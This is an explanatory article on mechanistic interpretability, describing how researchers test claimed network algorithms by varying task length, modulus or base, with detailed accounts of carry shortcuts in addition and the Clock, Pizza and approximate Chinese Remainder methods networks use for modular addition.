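# Varying task parameters to test whether a discovered mechanism is the real algorithm

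## Why change a task to find out what a network computes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, but nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the network's internal values. Its findings are often claims that a network runs a particular algorithm, such as adding column by column and carrying, or placing numbers on a circle and adding their angles, as some networks do for clock-style arithmetic.

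Claims about which algorithm a network uses are hard to check, because quite different procedures can give the same answers on the cases researchers happened to study. One way to check them is to vary the task. Many tasks belong to a task family, whose members follow one rule and differ only in a number or setting called the task parameter. Adding three-digit numbers and adding ten-digit numbers belong to one family, where the parameter is length. Arithmetic that wraps round at 7 and arithmetic that wraps round at 59 belong to another, where the parameter is the modulus. A third family varies the number base, which is how many different digits are used to write numbers. A general algorithm has consequences at every value of the task parameter, and rival procedures usually have different ones.

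### What it means to run an algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) treats an algorithm as a graph without loops, in which each node's value is computed from the values of earlier nodes. For column addition, the nodes would be the digits of the two numbers, the carry out of each column and the digits of the answer. The graph determines the output for every input, and also what the output would be if someone forced a node to take another value. In 21 + 38, the units column produces no carry and the answer is 59. If that carry were forced to 1, the answer would be 69.

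In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm if some translation links the network's internal values to the algorithm's intermediate values, and interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, if a network adds by carrying, changing whatever represents the carry inside it should change the answer just as changing the carry would on paper. Right answers alone don't meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful when its steps also match the steps inside the network.

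A network that seems to have learned the general rule may instead have memorised its training data or learned a shortcut. Memorisation means storing the answers to individual training examples, with no rule that covers new ones. A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on the cases used in training or testing but is not the general rule.

Memorisation is often easier to exclude than a shortcut. There are 10 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, counting leading zeros. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small network on 1.8 million of them, less than 0.02%, and it answered most other sums correctly. A table of the training answers would have been useless on nearly all of those. Memorisation is harder to exclude on small tasks. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, and a network could store the answers to all of them.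 Even a large task doesn't exclude a shortcut, because a shortcut also gets most unseen cases right.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or symbols such as a plus sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network adds information about the token's position. Each position has its own running list, the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and an MLP (a block of simple units) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. The last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is normally the output.

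Unless the training format reverses the digits, a network doing addition writes the answer from left to right. It has to produce the leading digit first, even though a carry that starts in the units column may change that digit. People adding with pencil and paper avoid this difficulty by starting with the units.

Researchers have several tools for studying the steps between a network's input and its output. One is the linear probe, a linear readout trained to recover a quantity, such as a carry, from the network's activations (its internal values on a given input). A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use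 of it.

Researchers get evidence that a network uses a component by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove or blank the component to see whether the behaviour depends on it. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs a network on 25 + 38, where the units carry, and copies one component's activations into a run on 21 + 38. If the output changes from 59 to 69, that component very probably transmits the carry. Since 69 is the answer to neither sum, a table of stored answers would be unlikely to produce it. The components that such experiments show to be responsible for a behaviour make up a circuit.

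Even a full set of these experiments can leave several explanations that fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. Larger networks had more explanations. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions, which suggests that a wider task may rule some explanations out. The problem is more fundamental if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. In that case, a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that,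 under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

### What a second value adds

Geiger and colleagues accept that result but reply that researchers hardly ever want an explanation of just one fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers want to know what the system will do in cases they have not tried. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both mismatch. A child with a general procedure should also cope when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the first test did not measure the competence it was meant to measure, and the child's representation of "same" applied only within a limited domain.

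The same reasoning applies to a task family. Two explanations may fit a network equally well at one value of the task parameter but imply different behaviour at another. The network's behaviour at the second value then counts against at least one of them. A value at which both imply the same behaviour is a poor choice, because it can't distinguish them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want AI research in general to work more like this, because a correct prediction about unseen data supports a theory in a way that a description of a finished network cannot.

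One shortcut for adding two numbers treats each column separately and decides whether to carry a one into it by checking only whether the two digits immediately to the right sum to 10 or more. This rule is always correct for two-digit numbers whose sum is below 100, so no test limited to those sums, however many it includes, could distinguish it from real addition.

The rule can fail on three-digit numbers. In 145 + 157, the units sum to 12, so the rule writes 2 and correctly carries 1 to the tens, which then sum to 10 and leave a 0. But the rule's carry into the hundreds depends only on the tens digits, 4 and 5, which sum to 9, so it adds nothing and gives 202. The correct answer is 302, because the carry from the units raises the tens sum from 9 to 10.

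The error therefore needs a column whose digits sum to 9 and a carry arriving from the right. Among the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more, so the hundreds digit of a random three-digit sum comes out wrong with probability 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%. A researcher who saw 95.5% accuracy on that digit might easily put the rest down to unfinished training. The thousands digit is at risk in the same way, and with both counted about 9% of three-digit sums contain an error. Every extra column is another chance to fail:

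| Digits in each number | Random sums with at least one wrong digit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 9.0% |
| 4 | 13.3% |
| 6 | 21.3% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| 20 | 60.0% |

(The figure for two digits comes entirely from sums of 100 or more, such as 45 + 57, which the rule turns into 2.)

A falling accuracy curve is weak evidence by itself, since networks lose accuracy on longer inputs for many reasons. The location of the errors is much stronger evidence. If a network follows this rule, every digit is correct except those immediately left of a column that sums to 9 and receives a carry. Those digits are always one too low, or 9 where the correct digit is 0.

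### The carry rule in real networks

Something close to this rule occurs in trained networks. Quirke and Barez worked out the algorithm of their one-layer network, predicted from it that the network would fail on long chains of carries, and then confirmed that it failed on sums like 445 + 555. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give the one-layer network's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901 instead of 1001, which is exactly what the carry rule produces. The two papers differ somewhat on how far to the right the network's computation reaches, but both attribute its failures to cascading carries.

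*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found a similar rule in three language models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, all small by current standards. It hypothesized that the models use only the next column to the right and guess when that column sums to 9. Overall accuracy could not settle whether this was right. The paper derives an expected accuracy of 97.4% for the first digit by treating all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, however, 9 is the most common sum, and guessing with even odds would give 95%. Mistral and Gemma scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, close to both figures.

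The sorted cases were better evidence. Mistral and Gemma did well when the tens column alone settled the carry. They did badly when the tens digits added up to 9, whether a carry came from the ones column, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142. If the models had never added a carry to the hundreds in these cases, they would have got every sum of the second kind right, so guessing fits the results better.

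Llama-3's weakness in addition appeared only with longer numbers. The model writes up to three digits as a single token, so it produces a three-digit answer in one step. Baeumel and colleagues had it add six-digit numbers, so that the answer took two tokens. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token then dropped sharply whenever that digit depended on a carry that began two columns to its right.

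### Three ways to change the task

The Llama-3 experiment gave the same network new values of the task parameter. This is the most direct test of whether a particular network has a general procedure, and success is hard to explain by a procedure that works only at the old values. The test is possible only when the input can express the change. A longer sum can be given as a longer input, but there is no way to specify modulus 61 to a network that was trained only on modulus 59 and doesn't receive the modulus as an input.

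Failure is harder to interpret than success. Millière and Buckner cite the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. People who know the grammar of their language, for example, still stumble over very long sentences. Similarly, a network might contain a sound procedure but fail because an unfamiliar input format keeps the right values from reaching it.

Another design trains a fresh network at each value, so no network has to handle values it wasn't trained on. This tests whether an explanation found at one value describes what training tends to produce across the family. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Among those 29, all 27 that could add contained the parts of one exact algorithm, which marks each column as carrying, not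 carrying or uncertain and then uses the lower-order columns to resolve the uncertain ones. The attention heads that did each job varied from network to network. The training data contained many extra examples of long carries, which the shortcut gets wrong, so the result does not show that networks would learn the exact method without those extra examples.

Newly trained networks also differ for reasons unrelated to the task parameter. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the modulus at 59 and still got different algorithms after small changes to the architecture and training settings. A researcher who trains one network at 59 and one at 61 and finds two algorithms therefore cannot yet attribute the difference to the modulus. The comparison needs at least several networks at each value, but most circuit studies examine only one network, as Biderman and colleagues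 complain.

In the remaining design, the network receives the task parameter as part of its input, and one set of weights has to handle every value. The networks that Quirke and colleagues trained on both addition and subtraction are a simple case, where the parameter is the plus or minus sign. Only this design lets a researcher alter the network's internal representation of the parameter while leaving the numbers unchanged. In one such network, patching the internal state that selects the operation turned digits of a subtraction answer into the correct addition digits 96% of the time. Correct answers at every trained value don't establish that the network uses one algorithm, because it may have a separate procedure for each value and switch between them. To find out, the researcher has to leave some values out of training and test the network on them.

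### Degrees of novelty

How much we can learn from a held-out case depends on how much it differs from the training cases. Suppose a network takes two numbers and a modulus, and must add the numbers under that modulus. We train it on every modulus from 5 to 50 except 23.

The mildest test is an unseen combination of familiar values. For example, 7, 9 and modulus 12 each appear many times in the training data, but 7 + 9 with modulus 12 never does. Correct answers on many such cases are evidence against memorisation, but the network could still have learned dozens of separate procedures, one for each modulus.

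Modulus 23 lies within the trained range but was left out of training. A network that had learned a separate procedure for each trained modulus would have none for 23, so correct answers suggest that the network uses the modulus as a quantity. However, it could also get some sums right by blending its answers for neighbouring moduli. For 20 + 15, the answer is 13 with modulus 22 and 11 with modulus 24, and their midpoint is 12, the right answer for 23. For 11 + 12, the neighbouring answers are 1 and 23, so the midpoint is again 12, but the right answer is 0. A good test set would include many sums like the second, where blending gives the wrong answer.

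Success at modulus 60, which is outside the trained range, is the strongest evidence of the three, since the network could not get the answers from stored cases or by interpolating between neighbouring moduli. Failure may mean very little, however. If the number 55 never occurred in training, its embedding is still close to its random starting values, so even a perfect procedure for modular addition would have no meaningful input. Inputs longer than any in training raise the same problem for positions the network has never seen.

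Looking inside the network can help to tell these failures apart. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located the intermediate values that a language model used on familiar inputs. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell between two bounds, and these values recorded whether the price passed each bound. They then changed details of the inputs that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, and checked whether the model still used the same internal values. The model's answer was more likely to be right when it did. On a standard measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, the best version of this check beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average.

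## How does a network do modular addition?

Networks that add under one fixed modulus are among the best understood neural networks, and a few lines of trigonometry describe much of what they compute. This makes them a good example of how much we can explain by studying a single modulus, and what remains uncertain until someone tests a second one.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in gaps in tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn that 6 comes after 5 only from its training examples. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000, and it took close to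 a million steps to get almost all of those examples right. Researchers call this late jump from memorising training examples to answering unseen ones correctly "grokking".

The jump doesn't always come. The networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table to train on, and effectively memorised what they saw. Of the changes that Power and colleagues tried, the most helpful was weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. It more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-layer network without weight decay got every training example right and every unseen one wrong. A little weight decay raised its accuracy on unseen pairs to almost 100%. Weight decay isn't strictly necessary, though, since the million-step run on division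 used none.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of their networks. For modular addition, the numbers sometimes lay around a circle, which was an early hint of how the networks do the addition.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out that method in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each input had three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

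They concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles, as a clock's hour hand does when it moves from 11 to 2 in three hours. Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm. It has three steps.

The embedding first turns each number into a point on a circle. If p is the modulus, the number a goes to the angle 2πka/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. For example, to compute 5 + 4 with modulus 7 and frequency 1, the network places neighbouring numbers 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°.

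The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points, using the identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give cosine −0.22 and sine 0.97 for the sum, which is the point at 102.9°, the position of the number 2. No step has to subtract 7, because the two angles add up to 462.9°, one full turn more than 102.9°, and a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

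Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate, at least when p is prime. The score equals the cosine of the summed angle times the cosine of c's angle, plus the product of their sines. The cosine and sine of c's angle are the same for every input, so the output layer can store them as weights.

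The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequencies 1 and 2 give:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

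Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.62. Frequency 2 puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2 and their scores drop below zero. The waves all peak together only at the right answer, so using both frequencies increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

The problem with a single frequency is much worse at modulus 113, where the nearest rival scores 0.998. Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime. Every frequency uses the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as that rival, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, and weight decay penalizes such large weights. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41,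 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the strongest rival 2.59, so multiplying the scores by 2 would be enough.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this. Under a simplified model of the network, the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found networks that used a single frequency, but rarely.

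### Do the weights implement it?

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the embedding weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves and gives the strength of each frequency. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had sizeable values, and the later layers made substantial use of five. Values that rise and fall like a sine or cosine wave as the input number increases are called Fourier features.

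Fourier features alone don't show that a network adds angles, so Nanda and colleagues compared the later layers with the formulas. The algorithm requires the MLP to produce the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each frequency. They read out the ten corresponding directions and found that the formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each. They then compared the network's roughly 1.4 million final scores, across all pairs and candidates, with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves. This formula has only five adjustable numbers but accounted for 95% of the variation. When they replaced the real scores with the formula, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell to about a fifth of its earlier value, so the part of the scores that the formula missed was evidently slightly harmful.

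The ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, earlier in the network. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

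Later studies have found the same features in other networks. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding and about 75% in networks with no attention. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues trained an image generator to take pictures of two letters, each standing for a number modulo 23, and draw the letter for their sum. Inside it, they found the products of sines and cosines that the addition identities require.

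*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) added a control that the original ablations lacked, in which frequencies were kept or removed at random. Its networks had two hidden layers and no attention, and they did addition modulo 31, where there are 15 frequencies. Keeping only the six strongest frequencies in the input weights gave 86% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 40% for keeping six random ones. Removing the six strongest gave 19%, compared with 62% for removing six random ones. The networks therefore depend on particular frequencies, and deleting part of the weights does not alone explain the damage.

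Sager and colleagues also fitted the cosine formula to the scores on the training pairs, and the fitted formula gave the right answer for every unseen pair. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any function of a + b − c that peaks at zero gets every sum right, and cosines fitted to a table of memorised training answers would peak there too. In the networks they trained in the ordinary way, the formula accounted for only 57% of the variation in the scores, compared with 95% at modulus 113. The remaining variation differed a good deal from one network to the next, so it gives little sign of a second method that they all share. The trigonometric account is still less complete for these networks than for the original one.

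### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it computes a weight for each position from the input and multiplies the value at that position by the weight. Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when every position always gets the same weight, so that the layer can only add the two embeddings.

Networks of this kind still learned modular addition at modulus 59, using a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network must identify which line the midpoint is on. Each line corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. The network can identify the line using absolute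 values, which an MLP can compute easily.

The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. This gives the Pizza score an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all have the answer 2. The Clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 1 in every case. The Pizza algorithm gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, because the two numbers lie farther apart on the circle each time. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

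Another reason a Pizza network needs several frequencies is that each one is weak on different pairs. At frequency 2, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90 instead of 0.22. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by cutting a Pizza network's embedding down to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for pairs certain distances apart. With three circles it was 91.4%, while an ordinary transformer cut down to three circles still got every sum right.

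Zhong and colleagues varied a setting they call the attention rate, which moves networks from one algorithm to the other. Attention is constant at a rate of 0, ordinary at 1, and a mixture in between. Networks with a low rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate, probably because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the study's strict test for circles, and the researchers left the methods of the rest largely unexplained.

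Accuracy can't tell the two algorithms apart, because both get every pair right. Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements:

- Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of a small change to the first number's embedding with the effect of the same change to the second's. The Pizza algorithm adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so the effects match. In the Clock algorithm they generally differ. The similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network.
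- Distance irrelevance takes the scores of the right answers and measures how much they vary among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to their variation over all pairs. It is low when distance largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The same two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

How well each formula fits the scores is a less reliable way to tell the algorithms apart. Sager and colleagues generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that the waves of either one accounted for 81% of the variation in the other's scores. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in all of their trained networks, which rules out the Pizza algorithm.

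However, ruling out the Pizza algorithm doesn't show that a network uses the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two are not really different. They examined the values entering the MLP in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. If the Clock network had already added the angles by then, the points for all input pairs should have formed a circle. Instead, they filled a disc in both networks, as midpoints do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the paper concludes that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together showed a third pattern, in which the two angles are still separate at this stage.

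The disagreement is partly about where in a network to look for the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in the output scores, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks mainly by the MLP's input. Two networks could share an early stage and still produce different patterns of scores. McCracken and colleagues go further and treat all these methods as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The sides agree that the networks represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies, but disagree about how the networks combine those angles, even at modulus 59, where both trained their networks.

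### An algorithm behind wrong answers

The networks discussed so far all answered unseen pairs correctly. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for the algorithm in networks that got almost all unseen pairs wrong.

The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Each unit has a list of weights for the first number, another for the second and a third for the possible answers. After training at modulus 97, in most units the three lists were waves with the same frequency. The input weights were nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than the smooth waves seen in transformers.

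The phase of the answer wave, meaning where its peaks lie, was the sum of the phases of the two input waves. A unit responds most strongly when both numbers are at the peaks of their waves. Because the phases add, the sum of the numbers is then at the peak of the answer wave, so the unit adds the most to the right answer's score. A single unit's scores are imprecise, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same single-frequency units at modulus 23 and proved, for a simplified version of the network, that these errors largely cancel when the scores from many units with evenly spread phases are added together.

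Swaroop then replaced 30% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Networks trained on these data got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, while random guessing would get about 1%. They probably did worse than chance because, for any first number, each answer is correct for only one second number. If that pair is missing from training, the first number appears in the training data mostly with other answers.

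Swaroop measured each unit's frequency and phases and built a new network from them, with perfect square waves for the inputs and smooth waves for the outputs, all of equal height. These idealised networks got 95.8% of unseen pairs right on average. The method also worked on networks trained on clean data that had only just memorised their training pairs. These networks got none of the unseen pairs right, but their idealised versions got 85%. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy stayed at chance, so the procedure doesn't create the phase relation by itself.

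The network therefore contained part of the algorithm even though its accuracy was only 0.40%. But Swaroop's procedure also added a good deal by making the waves regular, giving them equal heights and removing the units' biases, which shift the point at which each unit starts to respond. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases the networks had when they finished memorising, the idealised versions got only 37% to 63% right, compared with 67% to 86% with equal heights and no biases. These networks had learned much of the necessary phase structure but not yet the rest of a working method. Like a linear probe, the reconstruction shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues require an algorithm's steps to control the network's answers, so by their standard a network that is wrong 99.6% of the time doesn't implement modular addition.

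A failed reconstruction is weak evidence too. Swaroop also trained networks with tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. These networks got 99.6% of unseen pairs right, but their idealised versions got only 0.8%. The answer phase in these networks was often half a turn away from the sum of the input phases, and the idealising procedure didn't account for that.

Nanda and colleagues had better evidence about whether the network uses these frequencies. They removed the five key frequencies from the scores at earlier stages of training and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised and did not use those frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them did more and more damage, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The network was already using the angles to answer pairs that it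 had also memorised. The memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the last phase, which ended at about pass 14,000.

A common explanation is that weight decay favours whichever method gets the answers right with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this account correctly predicted two new effects. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. The other is semi-grokking, in which the late jump stops at partial accuracy.

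Nanda and colleagues could look for the five frequencies early in training only because they knew them from the finished network. Someone with only a failing network wouldn't know which frequencies to remove, which limits the practical use of these measurements.

### What held-out pairs establish

The network at modulus 113 trained on about 3,800 pairs and answered nearly all of the other 8,900 correctly. A table of training answers would contain none of those 8,900, so the network can't just be looking up answers in one. If the table treated 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 as the same entry, training on 30% of the pairs would let it answer about 30% of the unseen ones, still far below the network's accuracy. But many experiments train on 90% of the pairs, and such a table would then answer about 90% of the unseen ones. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by always putting a pair and its reversal together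 in either the training set or the test set.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is much weaker evidence of which method a network uses. A network can get all of them right with the Clock, the Pizza or one of the unexplained methods that don't use circles. Researchers had to measure the network's internals to distinguish between these methods, and they still disagree about the result.

Held-out pairs also don't show that the explanation holds at other moduli. Every unseen pair at modulus 113 uses numbers that appeared in training, and the network processes it with the same embeddings, five frequencies and output weights. This network cannot take another modulus, so testing the explanation elsewhere means training new networks, which might learn a different method. The moduli 23, 31, 59, 97 and 113 are all prime, and at a prime modulus every frequency puts each number at its own point on the circle.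 At modulus 12, frequency 4 puts all twelve numbers on just three points, so that 1, 4, 7 and 10 coincide. A network could use such a frequency to narrow the answer down to four candidates and other frequencies to choose among them, which is impossible at a prime modulus.

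## Does the algorithm stay the same when the modulus or the operation changes?

A network trained on addition modulo 113 can't answer questions about modulus 127. According to *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024), such networks have one token for each number below the modulus. The numbers from 113 to 126 therefore have no embedding, and the network can't output them. Researchers instead train a new network for each modulus and check whether the same explanation fits.

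### Exact and approximate cosets

When the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, the Chinese Remainder Theorem gives an exact way to narrow down the answer to a sum. Any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13.

To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can add their remainders on division by 7 and by 13. Dividing by 7 leaves 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Dividing by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 after wrapping round. The numbers that leave 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, so that is the answer.

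Each of these lists is a coset, which in modular addition means a set of equally spaced numbers that wraps round the modulus. A wave can pick out a coset. At modulus 91, for example, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it has the same value at 10, 23 and 36.

A prime modulus has no useful cosets, but McCracken and colleagues noticed that it has what they call approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that a frequency places close together on the circle. At modulus 66, for example, frequency 11 puts all the multiples of 6 at the same point. At modulus 67, each step of 6 moves a number about 5.4° round the circle, so 0, 6 and 12 are close together but no longer coincide. A unit that responds to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 6 and 12.

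The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is a template for algorithms that use a few frequencies, each of which narrows the answer down to an approximate coset. When the output layer adds up the scores, the correct answer gets the highest total because it is the only number near the middle of every coset. Clock and Pizza networks both fit this template, though they combine the two inputs differently.

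McCracken and colleagues first expected networks at composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. One of their networks at modulus 91, with main frequencies 35, 25 and 8, shows why they changed their minds. Frequency 35 is a multiple of 7, so it gives the exact remainder on division by 13, which leaves seven candidates. The exact theorem would then use the remainder on division by 7, which requires a frequency that is a multiple of 13, but the network had none. Frequencies 25 and 8 can still tell the seven candidates apart approximately. If all three frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 3 and the best of the other six candidates would score 1.40.

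Networks trained at composite moduli sometimes prefer exact cosets. At modulus 91, only 9 of the 45 possible frequencies share a factor with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random starting points, and each frequency appeared about equally often, as it did at the prime modulus 89. But at modulus 66, networks favoured exact cosets. They also needed far fewer units for frequencies 22 and 33, which map all 66 numbers to only three and two points, respectively. Small factors may matter more because a few units are enough to distinguish two or three points.

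The same analysis explains some of the non-circular embeddings in the study by Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues reproduced these shapes at modulus 91 and found that they appear when the two plotted directions have different frequencies, while directions with the same frequency gave circles.

### Frequencies across moduli

The template implies that networks need few frequencies even at large moduli. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks without attention at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and in transformers at 16 moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two such as 256, and numbers with many factors, such as 720. In every type of network, the count grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that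 transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention followed nearly the same curve.

McCracken and colleagues also derived an estimate of how many frequencies are enough. Let n be the modulus and m the number of frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other candidate by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

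For a 95% chance of a lead of at least a tenth, we set ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. The right-hand side is then 5.7 at modulus 113, so six frequencies are enough, and 7.6 at modulus 1,130, so eight are enough. Multiplying the modulus by ten always adds about 1.9. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied at modulus 113 made substantial use of five frequencies, close to the estimate of six.

The derivation assumes that every unit follows a clean wave, that the frequencies are random and equally strong, and that each frequency's contribution peaks at the right answer. Its approximation of the cosines is also poor far from their peaks, so the formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

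The factors of the modulus don't appear in the formula, but they can affect whether it gives a single answer. If the modulus and every frequency are even, the right answer ties with the number half the modulus away. Six random frequencies are all even about 1 time in 64.

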